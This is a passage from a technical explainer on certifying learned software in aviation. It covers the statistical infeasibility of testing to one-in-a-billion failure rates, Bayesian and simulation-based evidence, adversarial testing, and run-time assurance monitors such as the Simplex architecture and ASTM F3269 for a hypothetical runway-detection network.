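| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 100 years | 5 weeks |
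| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3.0 billion | 1 million years | 1,000 years |

These figures assume no failures during testing. A single failure raises the last requirement from 3.0 billion to about 4.7 billion hours, even if engineers don't change the software. If they do change it, the strict approach is to restart the test hours from zero.

Counting landings instead of hours does not shorten the testing for the runway network. Showing that it meets its limit of one catastrophic error in 500 million landings requires 1.5 billion faultless landings. With two-hour flights, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would again need about 1,000 years.

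Manufacturers have far less test experience than this when they apply for certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights. If all of them pass, the formula gives an upper limit of three failures per thousand flights.

### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic case against relying on such tests. The two NASA researchers took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated how long a system that just met this target would run, day and night, before its first failure:

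| Units on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli therefore designed a stricter test, which would reject a good system 5 per cent of the time and accept one ten times worse about 1 per cent of the time. The test has to continue until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 units.

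A reliability-growth model is unlikely to make the testing short enough to be practical. With this method, engineers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and carry on, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second would need a rate below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet their target. On the fitted curve, that would take 23 fixes, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. For the other programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

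Running tests faster than real time helps most with slow systems. Even so, if a system that reads one input a minute were tested at a thousand times its normal speed, the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years to appear. Butler and Finelli expected less benefit for flight control, because it reads at least ten inputs a second on a computer that is already busy. They also assumed that test units were too expensive for anyone to run more than about ten. Cheaper computing has since weakened both objections, at least for tests in simulation.

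Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that bug fixing yields less and less because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Testers then spend longer and longer finding faults that matter less. In one military-style command system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time at the 40th failure and 1,054 at the 130th. Total testing time was 22 times the estimate at the first point and 70 times the estimate at the second. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

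A fix can also introduce a new fault, which is a greater worry for the runway network than for ordinary code, where a programmer might change three lines and leave the rest alone. If the network misjudges snowy runways, engineers would usually add snowy images and retrain it. Retraining can change every weight, and so can also change how the network behaves in sunshine.

Engineers also cannot reach the target by combining several programs and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose three independently written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually fail together ten times in 100 million hours, one test system would have to run for more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of revealing it. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions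 of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### What a perfect record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude from a perfect test. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours is:

P(no failure in t more hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

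A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that strong confidence after a feasible test must come mainly from what the assessor had good reason to believe beforehand.

Success with earlier products provides only a little of that belief. If a company's method has worked on all of n similar projects, the same kind of reasoning puts its chance of working on the next at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Wright's *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (1995) presents a fuller model that also uses the operating record of each earlier product. Its examples suggest that even an excellent record raises confidence in a new product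 only modestly.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference updates a belief using new evidence. It normally requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than our engineering goal". It then calculates the result from the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this statement.

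Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Let g be the engineering goal, p the limit the assessor wants to claim, and θ the prior confidence that the goal has been met. For a test without failures, the least favourable case is that the rate is exactly g with probability θ and otherwise just above p. For small rates, the odds that the claim is true after T failure-free hours are then:

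odds = (θ ÷ (1 − θ)) × e^((p − g)T)

Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. Take a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the one for hazardous failure conditions, and an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹. The odds start at 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by only 19/9, or about 2.1:

T = ln(19/9) ÷ (10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 7.5 million hours

This is a quarter of the 30 million hours in the first table, and the fleet of 1,000 aircraft could fly it in two and a half years. If the assessor's prior confidence is only 10 per cent, the same formula requires 52 million hours. In the researchers' example, the usual formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Strong prior confidence reduces this to 69 million miles, while weak confidence raises it to 476 million.

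The gain is too small to make testing to the catastrophic limit practical. With 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ would still take about 750 million hours, or 250 years for the fleet. The formula also cannot support a limit stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test lasts.

Most of the argument therefore depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simpler safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, rather than on a proof that the learned software is correct. An applicant who entered 90 per cent without such support would be assuming most of what the test was meant to show.

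An update raises the same problem. In one of the researchers' examples, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death when the company installs new software. The company needs no more miles if it is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old, and 19 million more if it is 99 per cent sure. If it is 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, because the calculation no longer assumes strong prior confidence in the new version. A company that retrained its runway network every year could spend most of its time rebuilding confidence in it.

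A move to new operating conditions has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence only from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent, and adding more old scenarios would raise it very little.

### When more tests add less than they seem to

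The formulas treat each test as an independent trial, but a hundred approaches to one airport on one sunny afternoon are nearly the same trial repeated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allowed for doubt about independence. Conservative confidence in the system's reliability at first rose with each failure-free test, then levelled off and eventually fell towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests are too alike to reveal its faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites work in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the result.

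The test log also needs to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. A false alarm from a runway warning system causes a missed approach, while a missed danger can cause a crash. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when a log records failures without this distinction, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

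### Building confidence in service

Aviation authorities have never waited for three billion hours of testing before certifying an aircraft. Rushby and colleagues argue that when an authority certifies a new type, it needs confidence only that a small fleet will operate safely for its first few months. If it does, those months provide evidence that a larger fleet will be safe over the next few months, and so on.

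Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how quickly operation can expand on the evidence of a safe record. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident from the start that a system has no dangerous design faults, and wants 95 per cent confidence that no accident will happen in the next period, the fleet can operate in that period for up to three times as long in total as it already has without an accident. For a fleet of constant size, one safe year therefore supports the next three. If the manufacturer delivers aircraft at a steady rate, the growing fleet reaches the limit sooner, and one safe year supports only one more.

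Engineers already know that the runway network has faults, so they could at most claim perfection for the complete landing system, including whatever catches the network's errors, or claim only a very low failure rate.

This approach also exposes the first passengers to more risk than the official figures suggest. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim of 10⁻⁹ per flight that has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If it is wrong, the true figure might be as high as 10⁻³. The risk on the next flight could then be:

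0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. Proving an even lower figure with the same confidence would not help. Strigini (2025) gives a harsher example in workshop slides, where a 10 per cent doubt about a new airliner turns a claim of 10⁻⁷ into a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight. Accident-free flights reduce the worst-case risk slowly. If a claim of 10⁻⁵ is held with 80 per cent confidence, about 1,000 such flights are needed to bring the worst-case risk down to 10⁻⁴.

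An airline could gain experience more safely by running the runway network without connecting it to the autopilot. A conventional system would land the aircraft, and a recorder would compare the network's position with the one from the airport's radio beam. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft made 1.5 million landings in a year without a dangerous error, that would show that such errors occur in fewer than two landings per million. This evidence would be valuable, but it would fall a thousand times short of the catastrophic limit and would not show how the aircraft behaves when it follows the network.

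### Simulated hours

A simulator can run faster than real time, and engineers can run many copies at once. If 10,000 simulators each run at 100 times real speed, they log a million simulated hours every hour. They would complete the 3.0 billion hours needed for the catastrophic limit in 3,000 hours, or 125 days.

The runway network needs even less time, because engineers can skip the cruise. If each approach takes three minutes, 1.5 billion landings come to 75 million hours, which the simulators would finish in about three days. The computing load would be heavy, since each simulator would have to draw and process 1,000 images a second.

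The harder problem is whether the simulator is faithful. A perfect result limits the failure rate only in the simulated world. Suppose that one real landing in a million involves something the simulator draws wrongly or leaves out, such as a wet runway that reflects the approach lights in an unusual pattern. If the network makes a catastrophic error in one in a hundred of those landings, the real rate is:

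10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per landing

This is five times the limit, and no amount of simulator time would reveal it. To support the claim, engineers would need to know that the simulator is accurate in conditions so rare that most pilots never meet them. That evidence has to come from real flights, so the shortage of real flight hours also limits how well the simulator can be checked.

Comparing simulated with real results gives an early warning. The landing network that Li and colleagues attacked was less accurate on real images than on synthetic ones even before any attack. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about a hundred real images, but a gap visible in so few images is far larger than a limit of one in 500 million.

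Littlewood and Strigini add that the mix of test cases has to match the mix in service. Engineers can test rare conditions more often, a method called importance sampling, if they correct for it afterwards. For instance, if fog with a low sun occurs in one landing in 10,000, they could simulate it in one landing in ten and count each failure in those conditions as a thousandth. This saves a great deal of computing, but they have to think of the condition and know how often it occurs.

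These objections matter much less when engineers use a simulator to find faults than when they use it to measure a tiny failure rate. If the network misses the runway in a simulated snowstorm, engineers can check the case with real images and correct the fault, even if the simulator does not produce snowstorms as often as they occur in reality.

### Why the sums fail against an attacker

Every calculation so far assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet, but an attacker searches for the worst input.

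In the made-up network from the section on attacks, small random changes to every pixel typically move the calculated position by about two centimetres. A random shift of one metre would be 50 standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10⁵⁰⁰. A test lasting three billion hours at ten images a second would include only about 10¹⁴ images, so the network would pass. Yet an attacker who calculated the gradient could move the position by twenty metres at the first attempt.

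More hours of ordinary flying, real or simulated, do not narrow this gap.

### Testing by attack

Testers can instead try to break the network themselves, much as they do in the refutation testing that security standards call for. They start with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the runway network, it might say that the attacker:

- wants to move the aircraft thirty metres sideways without setting off a warning
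- has a copy of the weights and knows about every defence
- can place a printed sheet up to two metres square beside the runway, but cannot touch the aircraft.

A test result applies only to the threat model used in the test. A network that resists a two-metre sheet may fail against a four-metre one. Testers should normally assume that the attacker has the network's weights, because a copy may leak and because a pattern designed on another network may also work on this one.

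Testers also have to adapt the attack to the defence. Suppose a developer protects the network by rounding every pixel to one of sixteen brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel now usually makes no difference, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard attack then has no direction to follow, and the network looks secure. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, find a harmful pattern and make that pattern just strong enough to survive the rounding.

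Researchers have repeatedly broken defences in this way. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly. In 2020 a group led by Florian Tramèr broke thirteen more, even though the designers had tried to test them against adapted attacks. The group chose those thirteen as instructive examples, so the result does not mean that every defence fails. Adversarial training, for example, held up better in the 2018 study. Still, these results are a good reason to distrust a defence that only its own designers have attacked.

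Some weak attacks are easy to spot. If testers can change the image without limit, they should always succeed, because they could replace the runway with a blank field. If they fail, their search is faulty. An attack that uses the gradient should also do better than random changes of the same size. Tests of a landing system need to include the autopilot and the moving aircraft.

### What a failed attack shows

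One working attack pattern disproves the claim that none exists under that threat model. A failed campaign is harder to interpret. If a skilled team with access to the weights spends six months without success, an assessor can reasonably conclude that a similar team using the methods available at that time would probably need longer. That is useful in a security assessment, where assessors judge how much effort an attack takes.

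Attack testing does not give a failure rate. If testers try one printed pattern on 300 independent approaches and it never works, the formula from the start of this section shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that this pattern succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The figure does not cover a pattern that someone designs next year, because the 300 trials are not a random sample of future attacks. Testers would need to repeat the campaign when better attack methods appear and after each retraining.

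A mathematical proof can replace some testing. If a verifier has proved that no change of two brightness steps can move the estimated runway position too far in a given image, testers need not attack that image with such changes. They can spend their time on printed patterns, lasers and other attacks that the proof does not cover.

### A statistical certificate for black-box models

In 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a way to give regulators an estimate of a model's failure probability without requiring access to its weights. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then takes a correctly classified image, makes many randomly disturbed copies and, for each copy, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. A program, RoMA, checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming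 them first if necessary, and uses that distribution to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

The method works on networks of any size, and an outside laboratory could repeat the test. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

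It runs into trouble at the failure rates that aviation needs. Levy and Perl take 10⁻⁹ per hour as the target in their example, an automatic braking system for cars. They propose to calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind the generalisation bound described earlier. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence, it requires:

n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

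At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The failure-free formula needs only 4.6 billion samples for the same confidence, provided none fails, so using it would remove most of the testing. The units also don't match, because the target is per hour while the method measures failures per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if a wrong result on any image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

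A normal curve fitted to a few thousand samples can produce an estimate of one in a billion, but that estimate lies six standard deviations from the average, far beyond any of the samples. Checking that the curve fits the bulk of the data is weak evidence that it fits there. In one comparison on a language model, where the data were not normally distributed, the estimate was wrong by 0.17 percentage points. Levy and Perl consider this highly accurate, and for many purposes it is, but the error is 1.7 million times the aviation limit. In their braking example, they describe the procedure but report no measurements from a real system, so the example does not show that the method can reach such a limit.

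The proposal's certificate covers random disturbances and explicitly excludes malicious ones. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a "narrow but catastrophic" weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified. Attackers look for that kind of weakness. A certificate for the runway network might be good evidence of how it handles scratches on the lens or electrical noise in the camera, but the certified network could still follow a printed pattern off the runway.

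## Limiting the AI with a simpler monitor

Neither proofs nor tests can yet show that the runway network will never make a dangerous error. Run-time assurance is a way of designing the aircraft so that such an error does not cause a crash. A simpler program, which engineers can verify by conventional means, monitors the flight and disconnects the learned software if it steers the aircraft towards danger.

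### How a monitored landing would work

1. The network locates the runway, and the autopilot proposes a steering command based on that position.
2. An input manager checks the data from the other sensors, so that the monitor does not act on a faulty reading.
3. The monitor compares the proposed command, or the aircraft's actual path, with a safe envelope, such as a corridor around the glide path.
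4. A switch passes on the autopilot's commands while the aircraft is well inside the envelope. If the aircraft gets too close to the edge, the switch connects a backup instead.
5. The backup makes the aircraft safe, in this case by flying a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues called it the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha used it in an aerospace setting in 2001 and described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it does not have to do the learned function's job. For example, it could fly a go-around, which does not complete the landing but which engineers have known how to program for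 decades.

Deciding what the monitor should check is harder. The simplest monitor tests whether each output lies within a plausible range. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, warn that this may not be enough to show that an output is safe. For example, a runway position could be thirty metres too far left and still lie within the plausible range. Adding checks makes the monitor more complex, and so harder to verify.

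### The ASTM standard

From 2015 to 2017, NASA tested ground-collision avoidance, virtual fences and forced landings on small drones. The FAA took an interest, and the standards body ASTM set up a working group that published the first edition of F3269, covering only unmanned aircraft, in October 2017. The current edition, F3269-21 (ASTM International, 2021), covers aircraft in general, and its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural-network flight controller.

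Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, explain its main rules. Designers first list the conditions in which they want to use the learned function. For each condition, they need a monitor to detect misbehaviour and a backup to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or prohibit the learned function in that condition. The monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the function's worst failure would require. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical arrangement with the monitor at DAL A and the learned function at DAL C. This arrangement would fit within EASA's current limit if EASA accepted the monitor as protection.

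The standard's developers also wanted to let manufacturers upgrade the learned function after certification with little new paperwork. This would help a company that retrains its runway network every year, because most of the safety argument would depend on the unchanged monitor.

Brat and Pai (2023), writing for NASA in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, want developers to assure the learned function as well as monitor it, because the monitor and the function could interact in unforeseen ways. ASTM International, by contrast, says run-time assurance can replace conventional assurance of the function as well as add to it, though its standard F3269-21 warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor design. If authorities follow NASA, each retrained network will still have to meet the objectives for machine learning.

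### When to hand over

The monitor has to switch control to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. A state (the aircraft's position, speed and attitude) is recoverable if the backup can take over in that state and keep the aircraft inside the envelope. An aircraft can be inside the envelope but already past recovery, just as a car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed but cannot stop in time.

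There is also a delay, τ, between the sensors' measurement of a state x and the moment the backup takes effect. The learned function still has control during that time, so the rule is:

stay with the learned function only if every state it could reach from x within τ is recoverable

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) expresses the same idea with two regions. The backup must take over after the system leaves the inner region and before it leaves the outer one.

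For a go-around, let h be the aircraft's height above the lowest permitted point and v its rate of descent. Suppose the learned function could increase the descent with an acceleration of at most b, and the backup can reduce it with an acceleration of a. During the delay the aircraft loses vτ + ½bτ² of height, and its rate of descent grows to v + bτ. The backup needs a further (v + bτ)² ÷ 2a to stop the descent. The monitor must therefore hand over as soon as:

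h ≤ vτ + ½bτ² + (v + bτ)² ÷ 2a

An airliner on final approach descends at about 3.7 metres a second. If b is 0.5 and a is 1 metre per second squared, the handover height is 19 metres for a two-second delay and 35 metres for a four-second delay. An aircraft that starts its go-around below the handover height will touch the ground before it climbs. Touching the ground is usually harmless on a runway but dangerous on the grass 30 metres to its left. The monitor must therefore detect a sideways error at least five seconds before touchdown. The go-around gives no protection against an error that appears later.

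*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) shows that a monitor must look ahead by the recovery time plus two checking intervals. The monitor takes up to one interval to calculate a result, which must then stay valid for another interval until the next result is ready. If recovery takes five seconds and the monitor checks ten times a second, it must look 5.2 seconds ahead.

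Designers also have to decide when the learned function may take control again. If it can do so as soon as the aircraft returns to the envelope, control may switch rapidly between the two systems. For a landing, the safest rule is probably to finish the go-around before returning control to the learned function.

### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

Some military aircraft already carry such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Brat and Pai describe how it detects that an aircraft is about to hit the ground and warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and steers the aircraft onto a safe path. It protects against a pilot's errors instead of a neural network's, but the monitor and backup work the same way.

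Suppose a fighter is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second, so it loses 141 metres of height every second. To level out along a circle with a radius of one kilometre, it needs an acceleration of about four times gravity and 293 metres of height. With a delay of one second, the system has to act at about 434 metres above the terrain, plus a margin for errors in the map and the sensors. If it acted at 1,000 metres, it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

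The method works well for preventing ground collisions because a map shows where the ground is and climbing is nearly always the right escape. But during landing the aircraft has to fly towards the ground, so the monitor must determine whether there is a runway underneath. Auto-GCAS is worth having if it prevents most of the crashes that pilots would otherwise have. A monitor that justifies using an untrusted network must be shown to catch nearly every dangerous error, because the network would not be on the aircraft without the monitor.

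### Safety nets for collision avoidance

The safety net that Christensen and colleagues tested in August 2026 does most of its checking before the flight, when engineers store a correction for every table entry the network gets wrong.

The horizontal system used 40 small networks, which gave the right advice for 99.65 per cent of about 2.2 million table entries. The vertical system used nine networks, which were right for 97.77 per cent of about 36 million. The safety nets therefore had to store roughly 7,500 corrections for the horizontal system and 814,000 for the vertical one. Including the networks, the horizontal system took up about 5 megabytes and the vertical system about 223, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for a system that used only the table. Corrections made up 99.4 per cent of the vertical system's size. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation,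 and the system needs only one answer a second.

Using a worse network would not make the answers for the table's entries less accurate, because engineers would store more corrections. They could therefore choose a network for its size without weakening the safety argument. In flight, however, the program rounds each situation to the nearest entry, while the original system interpolates between entries. The guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding.

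The researchers also assumed that every aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a radio system that does not verify who sent a message. If an attacker broadcast the position of an aircraft that did not exist, the safety net would look up the advice that would be correct if the aircraft were real.

### Checking a runway position in flight

Nobody has a table of correct answers for runway images, so Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford and Airbus, used the runway's known shape as a check. For each of its four corners, their network gives a position in the image and the size of the error to expect. A conventional program works out which aircraft position and attitude would best explain the four corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. In simplified form, it adds up the disagreements:

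s = sum of (difference ÷ expected error)²

If s is too large, the program rejects the whole estimate. The researchers adapted this test from satellite navigation, where receivers use spare satellites to detect a faulty one.

The four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, so only two pieces of information are left for the check. If the expected errors are accurate, the chance that a sound estimate exceeds a threshold c is e^(−c/2). A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. The last minute of an approach has 600 images, so if the errors in successive images were independent, about 45 per cent of approaches would have at least one false alarm. To reduce this to one approach in 10,000, engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 31, and an error would then have to be one and a half times as large to trigger an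 alarm.

The best of the three networks located corners to within half a pixel on average in a set of 1,261 images. When the researchers moved the estimated far end of the runway by 184 metres, the values of s were clearly separate from the normal ones. The system processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The results are promising, but 184 metres is a large error. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform at unfamiliar airports.

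A more basic limit is that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. If the network shifts all four corners as though the aircraft were thirty metres to the right, the corners still fit one aircraft position perfectly and s stays small. A random fault is unlikely to shift the corners in this way, but an attacker with the network's weights could search for a pattern that does.

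### Why the multiplication is attractive

Suppose that the learned function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 100,000. If the two are independent, dangerous failures that nobody catches occur at a rate of:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This meets the limit for catastrophic failure conditions, and engineers can test both figures. Testing the first requires 30,000 failure-free hours, according to the formula in the section on testing. Engineers could test the second by giving the monitor 300,000 wrong runway positions in a simulator and checking that it catches them all.

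However, the second figure has to be the chance that the monitor misses an error *when the network has really failed*. Real failures are not a random sample of wrong positions. Many of them may come from low sun, fog or a dirty lens, which could also affect the monitor. If a share c of the network's failures has a cause that also blinds the monitor, the combined rate is:

10⁻⁴ × (c + (1 − c) × 10⁻⁵)

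| Share of failures that also blind the monitor | Combined rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

If one network failure in a thousand has a cause that also defeats the monitor, the system is a hundred times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. To rule this out by testing, engineers would need a huge collection of real network failures, which would take far longer to gather than simulated ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that there is no feasible way to validate that the two fail independently. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. The backup has to work too, because if one go-around in a thousand went wrong, the combined failure rate could not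 be better than 10⁻⁷ per hour, however good the monitor was.

### How one attack defeats both

An attacker can deliberately create a shared cause of failure. If the monitor contains a second network that uses the same camera images, one printed pattern could fool both networks. The chance that the monitor misses the resulting error could then be close to 100% instead of one in 100,000, and the crash rate would depend almost entirely on how often someone tried the attack.

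A shared navigation signal can be just as harmful. A landing system might use satellite navigation to choose which part of the camera image to search, while the monitor uses the same signal to check the result. At an airport with a taxiway parallel to the runway, an attacker could shift the satellite position by the distance between them. The network would then search the wrong part of the image and might mistake the taxiway for the runway. If it did, the monitor would miss the error because the camera and satellite positions would agree.

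Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor and the backup not be disabled by conditions that make the main function fail. To ensure this, engineers have to trace every sensor, power supply, clock and data file that the parts share. They also have to consider what an attacker could do to each one, which an ordinary analysis of random failures leaves out.

### Separate sensors and voting

The obvious remedy is to give the monitor different sensors from the AI's. A painted pattern that fools the camera cannot affect the airport's radio beam. An inertial system measures the aircraft's acceleration and rotation from inside, without any outside signal that an attacker could imitate, but its errors grow with time. One that drifts by a nautical mile an hour is wrong by about 5 metres after ten seconds and 30 metres after a minute. It could expose a sudden jump of 30 metres in the runway's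 apparent position, but not an attack that moved that position by half a metre a second.

A monitor with three sources can vote by taking the middle value of the positions from the camera, satellite navigation and the radio beam. An attacker then has to falsify two of them. The choice of sources matters more than their number. If two of the three are networks using the same camera, one pattern could mislead both networks, and they would outvote a correct radio beam.

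Different sensors do not help if the software combines their readings badly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its laser scanner detected her soon after the radar did. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Better methods exist now, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure their behaviour.

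### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input is unlike the network's training data. It might compare the network's internal calculations for an image with those for the training images, or run several networks and check whether they disagree. If the runway network had never been trained on images of snow, a good detector would reject a snowy image before the autopilot used the network's result.

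Flagging unfamiliar images is not a reliable way to catch wrong answers, because the network may handle an odd image correctly and misplace the runway in an ordinary one. The network's estimate of its own error is also unreliable. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be badly wrong on unfamiliar images while reporting high confidence, so they added the check on the runway's shape.

Attackers can try to fool the detector as well. In the notation used earlier for evasion attacks, let q be the detector's score and t the level that triggers an alarm. The attacker now looks for:

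maximise L(f(x + d), y) over every d in D for which q(x + d) ≤ t

If the detector is a network, the attacker can calculate its gradient and search for a change that satisfies both conditions. Carlini and Wagner defeated the ten detectors mentioned earlier with attacks adapted in this way. Having to pass the detector can still make an attack harder, especially a printed one that has to work from many distances. But a detector's success rate on snow or glare does not apply to images designed to pass it.

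An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. Someone who repeatedly dazzled the cameras at a busy airport could force one aircraft after another to go around, much as the false collision alerts near Washington led three crews to abandon their approaches.

### The case for trusting the guards

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make a general argument for relying on monitors, which they call guards. No feasible test can establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers also have to understand how a critical system works, and they do not understand trained networks well enough for that. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose treating the network as an untrusted component and proving the safety of the conventional software around it. They call this the dependability perspective and urge engineers to adopt it in place of the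 trustworthiness perspective, which aims to make the AI itself reliable enough through training, analysis and testing.

Their approach also allows a better calculation than multiplying two failure rates. If a guard is simple enough, an assessor can estimate the probability that it is perfect, in the sense used for conventional software. Then:

P(uncaught failure) ≤ P(network fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

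A perfect guard catches every dangerous error, including those in fog, so engineers no longer have to show that the network and the guard fail in different conditions. But they still need to be very confident that the guard is perfect. Rushby roughly estimates a 10⁻⁴ probability that Level A software is imperfect. If the guard has that probability and the network fails once in 10,000 hours, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for catastrophic failures. A guard much simpler than ordinary flight software might be less likely to be imperfect, but it would count as perfect only if it also coped with false sensor signals.

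The argument is strongest when the monitor can use conventional sensors. For example, if a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is another good candidate, because conventional instruments already measure speed, bank angle and the angle at which the wing meets the air.

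Even a monitor built from conventional software can be dangerous. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional software meant to prevent a hazard, but it acted on a false sensor reading. A monitor that can override the autopilot could do the same. Brat and Pai therefore ask for evidence that the monitor itself adds no hazards.

Perception is the hardest case, as Bloomfield and Rushby admit. A monitor has to locate the runway before it can check whether the aircraft is heading for it, and locating the runway may require AI. On the road, a conventional program can at least detect that something is in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that groups points from a laser scanner. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. Engineers can use this to calculate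 a safe speed. A runway has no such simple feature to detect, because it is as flat as the grass beside it.

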